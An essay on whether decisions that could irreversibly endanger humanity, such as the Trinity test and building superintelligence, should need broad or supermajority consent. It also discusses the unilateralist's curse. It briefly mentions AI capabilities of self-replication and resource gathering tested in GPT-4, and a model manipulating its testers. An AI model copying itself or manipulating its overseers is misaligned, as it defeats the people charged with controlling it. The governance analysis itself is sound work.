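# Consent and Supermajority Rules for Decisions That Could Irreversibly Endanger Humanity

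## Who decides when everyone is at risk

A handful of people can make decisions that might kill everyone or leave humanity permanently worse off. The first test of an atomic bomb was one such decision, and building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, may be another. Political philosophers have long asked what gives anyone the right to decide for others. The question is harder here because the worst outcome would leave nobody to undo it or to receive compensation. One proposed answer is a consent requirement, which would allow such a step only after a large share of the people it endangers have approved it. It might require a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters of the votes, whereas ordinary laws usually need little more than half.

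### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion in a test codenamed Trinity. Three years earlier, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that such a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the worry that the explosion might heat the air so quickly that nitrogen nuclei began to fuse, and that the energy from each fusion might set off more. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, put the probability very low. J. Robert Oppenheimer discussed the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and the two concluded that they needed further experiments to rule it out. By the day of the test, nobody had done the experiments to measure how readily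 two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could call ignition impossible.

According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would go ahead only if the odds of catastrophe were below about three in a million, and thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to gamble with the end of mankind. Bethe recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that shortly before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

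Wiescher and Langanke date the best-known report on the danger to 1946, the year after the bomb was tested. Those in charge in July 1945 were relying on earlier estimates such as Bethe's. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) tells the story as if the physicists finished the report before the test.

Teller wrote the report with a fellow physicist, Emil Konopinski, and a technician, Cloyd Marvin. Their method was to compare two rates at every temperature *T* that the air might reach: the rate *G*(*T*) at which fusing nitrogen would produce energy, and the rate *L*(*T*) at which the hot air would lose it. They called the ratio the safety factor:

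*S*(*T*) = *L*(*T*) / *G*(*T*)

A nuclear fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the burning region loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fragments carrying up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The fragments collide with other nuclei and heat them, and some of that heat passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" had no measured probability of fusion to work from, so it estimated one from the size of the nuclei, and where there was doubt it used the assumption that made the danger look greater. It still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

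The margin shrank as the temperature rose, though, and the three thought that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In their last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they pointed to "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called further work "highly desirable".

Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did that work in the early 1950s, using a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion probabilities. By then the United States was moving on to hydrogen bombs up to a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity device. The measured probabilities were smaller than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the margin was wider than they had calculated. Alexander Zucker, who helped take the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told the physicists directly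 what the data were for.

The project was secret, and the 1946 report stayed classified until 1979. Even the people taking the measurements did not know what they were for. The rest of humanity, whose lives were also at stake, had no say because they could not have known that anyone was considering the question.

Much can still be said in the physicists' defence. They took the danger seriously and judged it correctly. Asking the public would have meant disclosing the bomb in the middle of a war. They also worked for an elected government, so American voters had indirectly authorised people to take wartime decisions for them. But people in Brazil or India had given Washington no such authority, and igniting the atmosphere would have endangered them too. The safe outcome also does not settle whether the decision was the physicists' to take. Häggström points out that we now know the atmosphere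 could not have ignited, but those in charge did not know this at the time.

### What makes a decision legitimate

The Trinity test was a unilateral action, one that a single person, company or state takes on its own judgment although the effects fall on others. It was legitimate if the people who made the decision had the right to make it for everyone else. Whether they decided well is a separate question, since a usurper can govern wisely without having the right to rule.

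A decision procedure can gain legitimacy from being fair or from being reliable. A fair procedure gives the people affected a proper say and does not rank some of them above others, while a reliable one is likely to reach the right answer. A lottery that gave every living person an equal chance of becoming the decision-maker would be perfectly fair, but the person chosen would almost certainly know too little nuclear physics to decide reliably. A closed group of physicists of Bethe's calibre would be far more likely to reach the right answer, but would deny almost everyone affected a say.

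The decision to test the bomb involved two questions. The first was how likely ignition was, which physicists could answer better than anyone. The second was how small the chance had to be, given what the bomb was for. When extinction is possible, most people would rather have the physics right than have a vote, but reliable physics settles only the first question. Compton's three in a million was an answer to the second, and training in physics gives nobody special authority over it. Someone in a neutral country might have accepted the whole calculation and still thought that no chance was worth taking for an American weapon.

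In Häggström's example, a taxi driver comes to a canal bridge that is starting to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver may well be the best judge of the odds, but the passengers are still the right people to ask because their lives are at risk.

It is easy to ask four people in a car for their consent, but asking a whole population requires a procedure. Here, broad consent means approval by a large share of the people an action would affect, given through an agreed procedure. The procedure needs a threshold, the share of votes a proposal must win to pass. A majority rule sets it just above one half, a supermajority rule sets it higher, and unanimity requires every vote. The status quo is whatever continues if the proposal fails, which in these cases usually means that nobody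 takes the dangerous step.

Raising the threshold shrinks the group that can stop a proposal, as a vote among 100 people with no abstentions shows:

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 51 | 50 |
| Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Three quarters | 75 | 26 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 |

In the last row, every voter has a veto, the power to block a proposal alone. A rule can also give a veto only to particular members, while everyone else votes as usual.

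High thresholds favour the status quo because they let a minority block what a majority wants. That is their purpose when acting might be fatal and waiting is safe. When people would also die because of waiting, for instance because the technology would cure diseases, those who block it are making a life-or-death decision for others too.

### Who decides about frontier AI

Häggström sees a close parallel to Trinity in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. OpenAI had examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It judged that GPT-4 probably could not do so yet, wrote that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released it. Unlike the taxi driver, who asked, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by Häggström's reckoning asked very few or none of the eight billion people concerned. The AI case is worse than the bomb in one respect.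 Teller and his colleagues could compare energy gains with losses in a single ratio, but no comparable calculation gives a reliable probability of catastrophe from a new AI model.

Not everyone who makes these decisions defends the arrangement. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people decide. At the time of the interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. In September 2026 Amodei was still voicing the same unease and suggested some form of joint governance rather than control by government alone,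 according to *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

Decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, rest first with company leaders and boards. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out who holds which votes at one such company, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. A single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. A second special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic tells them in the filing that they "generally will not be able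 to affect the outcome of any matter".

The founders' share of the vote goes the way most of the seven choose, so four people can be enough to decide the outcome. If most of them cannot agree, their share follows the split among public shareholders. The trust is the obvious counterweight because its members can pick most of the directors, but its strength is open to argument. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Either way, the structure divides power among founders, trustees, staff and investors and gives the rest of humanity no vote, although the risks described in the same filing include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

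Governments play only a marginal role in these decisions, at least in the United States, where these companies are based. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. The name is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not an agreement about superintelligence in the sense used here. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

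In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors may well catch things that a company has missed, but none of these commitments gives anyone outside a company the power to stop it from training or releasing a model.

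Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that it has its own legitimacy. In a free society people may do what the law does not forbid, and elected legislatures can forbid things, so if Congress has left frontier AI largely to its makers, that too is a decision by elected representatives. This argument is respectable for most products but weaker here, for the same reason as at Trinity, because Congress answers to American voters and the risk extends to people in other countries. Häggström doubts that the argument works even within one country. In Häggström's view, democratic consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who were well informed about it, and in August 2025 Häggström could find neither.

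### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a short statement that would reverse the default. It objected that companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The signatories, tens of thousands of them, "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until there is:

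1. a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and
2. "strong public buy-in".

The operative text is a single sentence. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces a preamble that describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

The two conditions correspond to the two grounds of legitimacy. Scientific consensus is meant to make the answer reliable, and public buy-in gives the people at risk a say. The prohibition lifts only when both conditions hold, so neither scientists nor the public can overrule the other's objections. Under the statement, companies would also have to persuade everyone else before developing superintelligence, whereas at present anyone who thinks it too dangerous has to persuade the companies to stop.

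The statement is too incomplete to apply as a rule. It sets no number for "broad" or "strong", so it is unclear whether there would be a consensus if 80% of the relevant scientists thought a project safe and 20% thought it might kill everyone. It also leaves open who counts. The scientists might be only AI researchers, or they might include specialists in security and other fields, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build them. The public might be that of the United States, that of every country with a leading AI company, or the adult population of the world. The institute's own polling found 64% support for the statement, but this measured support for the prohibition, not whether people would agree to lift it.

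There is a good reason for the statement to be vague. Its preamble gives the aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and far fewer people would have signed a text that committed them to, say, a two-thirds vote of all the world's adults. But a government that wanted to turn the statement into law would have to set the numbers, define the electorate, and name someone with the authority to declare that both conditions hold.

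## Deciding which actions need wide consent

A consent requirement that covered every risky decision would bring ordinary life to a halt, so whoever designs one must first settle what it covers. Company boards and national parliaments stop being enough when an action meets all four of these tests:

1. Its worst outcome is irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo it or compensate for it afterwards.
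2. That outcome threatens nearly everyone, wherever they live.
3. Nobody can opt out of the risk.
4. The probability of the worst outcome is more than negligible.

If any one of these conditions were dropped, the requirement would also cover decisions that existing procedures handle well enough. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, people can lose their jobs in countries that have no say in the decision, and they cannot opt out. But the Fed can cut rates at a later meeting, and governments can support the unemployed in the meantime. A chemical plant beside a town might explode and kill thousands of people who had no way to avoid the danger. Their deaths would be irreversible, but the danger is local, so a national parliament can represent everyone it threatens. A vaccine offered to every adult on Earth might kill a few of those who take it, but each person can decline it.

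The probability test keeps the rule from covering everyday actions. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. The test also helps answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose *Should GPT exist?* (2023) asks critics of AI companies who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Those inventions changed life for nearly everyone, and people could hardly opt out, but nobody had reason to think that a printing press might end humanity.

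Trinity plainly met the first three tests. Whether it met the fourth depends on where negligible ends.

### Where to draw the probability line

Häggström looks for the line by imagining different probabilities that a new AI model will kill everyone. At 10⁻³⁰, a decimal point followed by 29 zeros and a one, the risk is not worth worrying about. At one in a million it is harder to dismiss:

8,000,000,000 people × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths

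An expected death toll is an average over possible outcomes, although in reality either everyone would die or no one would. Häggström still thinks an expected toll of 8,000 is "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. With today's population, Compton's limit of three in a million would mean an expected toll of 24,000.

Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on whether that is sound. Counting future people makes the problem clearer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which raises the expected loss from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. On some of his larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or runs minds on computers, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ gives an expected loss of trillions of lives.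 Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out even ordinary actions such as crossing a street.

Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". With 8 billion lives at stake, a 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

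Readers have misunderstood the figure in two ways. Some took it for a forecast, so Aaronson explained in a follow-up that it was a tolerance, meaning the highest risk he would accept. He then gave a separate forecast, also about 2%, that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction, and he thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Häggström describes the 2% as a risk taken in return for AI's help against other threats to our survival, which is not the trade Aaronson defined. Someone might accept a 2% risk to escape a larger danger but refuse it to learn what came before the Big Bang, so a tolerance means little unless we know what benefit it is for.

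The 2% figure is also one person's tolerance for risk. The level of risk at which a consent rule requires those in charge to ask for consent should be much lower. If a vote were required only above 2%, someone who would refuse any risk over 1% would have no say about a risk of 1.5%. A low threshold would also send some harmless projects to a vote. No calculation yields the right figure, but one in a million, close to Compton's limit, seems a reasonable place to start.

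A low trigger also makes expert disagreement less of an obstacle. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The self-selected audience at the public event at Harvard that the paper describes gave a median of about 50% before it began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the survey question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects further estimates, from about 10–25% for the heads of leading AI companies to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

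These estimates are opinions about AI in general, not measurements of a particular project. If the risk threshold for a vote were 2%, the experts would disagree about whether to hold one, but if it were one in a million, even an estimate of 0.01% would be a hundred times the threshold.

### Adding up the risk

Whatever the number, it matters what it applies to. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as well. Suppose each release carries its own 2% risk. The chance that at least one of *n* releases ends in catastrophe is

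1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Releases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

The total risk passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep it at 2% over all 35, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The sum assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether this kind of AI is dangerous at all, each safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe too, so the total risk grows more slowly. But companies release new models because they are more capable, so a harmless GPT-6 would be weak evidence that GPT-9 will be harmless.

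The threshold for requiring wide consent has to apply to the combined steps that all developers take towards the same capability. A company may regard a 2% risk from its own release as modest, but the people endangered are exposed to the total risk from every developer's releases.

### The cost of waiting

The tests treat acting as the dangerous choice. Bostrom, long one of the best-known advocates of reducing extinction risk, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that not acting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during surgery but will die of the disease without it.

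The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

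which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

A third option is to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the yearly risk of dying while we wait with the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay in the model is 9.4 years. The risk is still about 19% by then, but launching is the better choice because the harm from another year of ordinary deaths would outweigh the benefit of another year of safety work.

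The model's recommendations can change greatly with its assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. Discounting future years at 3% a year changes the best choice to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also assumed to be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Bostrom puts more weight on a more detailed model in which safety work goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In that model, the best course is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

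Bostrom adds that delay harms some people more than others. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may put off the launch, and their successors may have their own reasons to delay. A pause could also push development into secret programmes or less scrupulous countries, require a frighteningly powerful enforcement system, or become a permanent ban. As a warning, Aaronson cites the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who he says were certain they were saving the world but left it burning more fossil fuels.

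Much of this is right, and it rules out any consent procedure that treats the status quo as harmless. But Bostrom's models count only the length and quality of the lives of people alive now. He acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. The omission greatly affects his conclusions. In the models, a 19% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 19% of the population, although only extinction would leave nobody to carry on.

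In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström objects that the models also leave out what people want. He suspects that few of us would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He complains that "Bostrom says not a word about consent" and argues that approval by a solid majority of the world's population is the least one could ask for. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery, writing that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate.

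Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform the choice regardless of who should make it. The reply is fair, but it also largely supports the case for requiring consent, since doctors who are sure that an operation will lengthen a patient's life still need the patient's permission. If Bostrom is right about the benefits, he can make a strong case to voters, and many of the old and sick may agree with him.

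A harder version of the objection is that not acting may also meet the four tests, because deaths from disease are irreversible, they come to nearly everyone and nobody can opt out. That is true for the individuals who die while waiting. But humanity as a whole can refuse this year, learn more and agree next year, whereas nobody can reconsider after extinction. This difference disappears if the refusal is permanent. Banning superintelligence for all time would also be an irreversible choice for everyone, so it should need wide consent too. A designer can avoid this problem by giving every refusal an expiry date.

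The two kinds of loss are also closer in size than either side tends to admit. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. A 2% risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, or roughly two and a half years of deaths at that rate. So even someone who counted only present lives, and believed superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it launched, should be willing to wait about that long to remove a 2% risk.

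### Who applies the tests

Developers know most about their own systems, but they are badly placed to judge whether they need anyone's permission. Commercial interest is only part of the problem. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. Those with the most to gain will tend to set the level of risk that requires consent too high. Their governments have some of the same incentive, since a country that leads in AI may get much of the benefit while everyone shares the danger.

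Häggström would make developers prove that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Developers should bear that burden, but someone else has to judge the proof, preferably a body whose members do not all come from the countries that stand to profit. The body need not reach agreement, since a rule could require a vote whenever, say, a fifth of qualified assessors put the programme's risk above the threshold. This would let pessimists force a vote without letting them decide the result. It also allows for errors in the assessors' estimates.

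No developer can currently show that the risk from frontier AI is below one in a million, so a strict reading of that threshold would require a worldwide vote on every new model, which would be absurd. One vote could instead cover a programme up to a stated level of capability, with another vote before anyone went beyond it.

Developers would then have a reason to break a programme into pieces. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through a series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch. A company could honestly describe each of these as a minor update. American banking law addresses a similar problem. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and a customer who splits up a deposit to avoid the report commits an offence. A consent rule could likewise add up all the steps taken towards a capability since a fixed date, regardless of who took them.

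Relabelling is harder to stop. A rule that applied to "superintelligence" would be only as good as its definition, and the White House accord uses the term loosely. A developer could also call a system a research model and keep it inside the company. But as Häggström observes, a model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if it can manipulate the staff who test it. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to build first and pause afterwards, because the dangerous system would already exist when the pause began. The rule should therefore depend on what a system can do or what its makers are trying to make it do, and the vote should come before they build it. An exemption for national security would defeat the rule, since any government could then continue the work by moving it to its military.

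## Why well-meaning actors go wrong when each decides alone

Unilateral action would be risky even if nobody stood to profit from it. Suppose several people can each take a dangerous step, all of them care only about the common good, and each is a fairly good judge of the danger. If each decides alone, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them is too optimistic. The more people who could take the step, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be too optimistic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

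One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced them, but it made no difference how many of them knew better, because one introduction was enough.

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking up was a mistake. But other physicists were making the same discovery, and any one of them could have revealed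 it even if all the others had stayed silent.

### How individual errors add up

Bostrom and colleagues model the problem with *n* actors, each of whom wants to carry out a project only if its true value *V* is above zero. None of them can see *V*. Each sees *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's and as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if the result is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the project is harmful, so that *V* is negative, an actor holds back only when the error is smaller than −*V*. The chance that at least one of the *n* actors goes ahead is therefore

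1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ

Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each actor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly judges the project worthwhile only if the error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 58%. With 20 actors, it is 97%.

The actors in the model go wrong even though none of them is reckless or biased, because the decision falls to whoever has the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bidders at auctions face the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

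Under a majority vote, the actor with the middle estimate decides the outcome. The bad project, whose true value is −1, then passes only if at least three of the five actors misjudge it, which happens 3% of the time. If the project's true value is +1 instead, it passes 97% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
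|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can act alone) | 58% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42% |

Unanimity has the opposite fault. It almost never lets the bad project through, but any one pessimist can block the good one, and this happens 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, and cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) extends the point to censorship. If any member of a review panel can stop an article, the most alarmed reviewer decides whether it is published.

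A designer whose only worry is reckless action should not simply hand out vetoes. Whether requiring four approvals is better than requiring three depends on how much worse it is to take a bad step than to miss a good one. The form of the veto matters too. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) argue in *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power* that majority rule with a veto for each member is better than the common forms of unanimity. Under that rule, a member with mild doubts can vote no without blocking the proposal.

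### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. Under this principle, anyone who means well and could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group would no longer act too often or too rarely if everyone followed it. People can follow the principle by deliberating together, correcting their own judgment or deferring to the group.

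Deliberation makes the best use of what everyone knows. If the five actors in the model average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.45, and they take the bad project only 1.3% of the time. Averaging works better than a majority vote because it uses the size of each actor's estimate, not just whether the estimate favors the project.

Actors can consult each other fully only if they know who the others are, have time to talk and are free to share what they know. If the question is whether to publish a dangerous discovery, explaining it to everyone concerned may amount to publishing it. Well-informed people also still disagree. But even incomplete consultation can help a good deal. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for groups that campaign on the treatment of possibly conscious AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations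 that each judge a tricky decision correctly 90% of the time. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is only 35%. If criticism from inside and outside cut each group's error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%.

An actor who cannot consult anyone can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Someone inclined to go ahead can reason that their choice matters only if all the others hold back. If the others do hold back, they must have estimated the action's value to be lower, which suggests that the actor's own estimate is too high. The actor should therefore go ahead only if that estimate is more than barely positive.

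The more actors there are, the higher the estimated value each should require before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where the true values of projects and the errors in actors' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If four actors follow that rule instead of acting on any estimate above zero, the chance that at least one of them takes a project worth −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while the chance that at least one takes a project worth +1 is still 94%.

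To use this method, people need to know roughly how many others could act, how accurate everyone's judgment is and how common good projects are. They also need to expect the others to reason the same way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people can do this, and later experiments support that doubt. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. People usually acted alone too readily, even when others might have known more.

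In one of the games, a group had to find a prize in one of two boxes. The group opened box A unless any member insisted on box B. Each player received a private hint with a stated chance of being right, and had to decide how reliable a hint had to be to justify insisting. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a simulation from the results. With three players and a one-cent prize, people insisted once a hint was about 76% reliable, close to the best cut-off of 75%. With 40 players, the best cut-off rose to about 96%, but the cut-off people used rose only to 77%.

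But Lewis and colleagues also found that players acted less often when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high, because people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. Few companies can build frontier AI, so their leaders may feel some of the same reluctance. It would be unwise to count on that, since those leaders also have investors and competitors, which the players did not.

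Deferring to the group requires less reasoning from each person. People keep their own opinions but do not act on them, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that puts one person in charge would remove the unilateralist's curse. If the tallest of the five actors always decided, the group would take the bad project 16% of the time, as often as a single actor would. A majority vote is better because it also protects the group from one person's mistakes.

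If the law already assigns the decision to somebody, the actors can follow it. But national law is not enough for a global danger, because the country with the most optimistic government will tend to permit the step even if others forbid it. Sometimes the actors can agree on a new procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Actors who cannot communicate can still imagine a vote, and go ahead only if they think a majority of those able to act would approve.

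None of this is yet a reason to give the public a say. In the model, a vote among five competent people is already reliable, and five AI executives could hold one without asking anybody else. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether such a vote should include everyone the step would affect. But they note that polling only those who can act biases the result towards approval, because it leaves out people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and so never built the means to carry it out. A vote among the companies trying to build superintelligence would have this bias. Apart from correcting this bias, the case for asking everyone else has to rest on their right to a say over their own lives.

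### Where existing institutions already help

If the unilateralist's curse were as strong everywhere as it is in the model, the world would be much worse off. Many cities could afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the rest of the world's objections. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions already deal with much of the problem. When governments negotiate over shared dangers such as pollution, they exchange information and estimates.

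Sometimes it is even useful for individuals to be too optimistic. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for trials, which are meant to catch any harm. Most people who start a business on an idea everyone else thinks is worthless will fail, but the economy benefits from their attempts.

Armstrong sees three gaps in this protection. Societies prepare badly for disasters so rare that nobody remembers the last one. Some areas are weakly regulated. In the 1920s, for example, no government was equipped to stop companies from putting lead in petrol. And new technologies usually arrive before anyone has written rules for them. Armstrong put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three gaps. Frontier AI still fits that description in the United States, where the voluntary commitments of 2026 give no outsider the power to stop a release.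 Armstrong's argument therefore supports a consent rule for a few extreme risks but counts against a general duty to ask permission.

### When the lone dissenter was right

Many people have been right to defy everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and say it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone had always followed their principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) builds its case on that concession, citing Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people whose unilateral acts did great good. Hornbein argues that dissenters already face ridicule, lost funding, lawsuits and sometimes prison, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. Hornbein adds that where special caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, people already understand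 the dangers, and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem.

The examples of Semmelweis, Schindler and Tubman are good evidence against habitual deference, but weaker evidence about steps that could end humanity. Semmelweis told doctors to disinfect their hands before delivering babies, and a hospital could have dropped the practice the next day if it had not worked. Schindler and Tubman risked their own lives to rescue people from governments and slaveholders whose goals differed from theirs, and the people in danger would have voted for the rescue. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that freedom to act alone can be beneficial if the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, or if the person who acts bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Building superintelligence meets neither condition, because the possible harm is vast and irreversible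 and would fall on everyone.

Petrov's case is the closest to the subject, and it supports caution. In 1983 the Soviet officer judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. A consent requirement would still leave people free to use their own judgment to avoid setting off something irreversible, as he did, because it restricts those who want to take the dangerous step.

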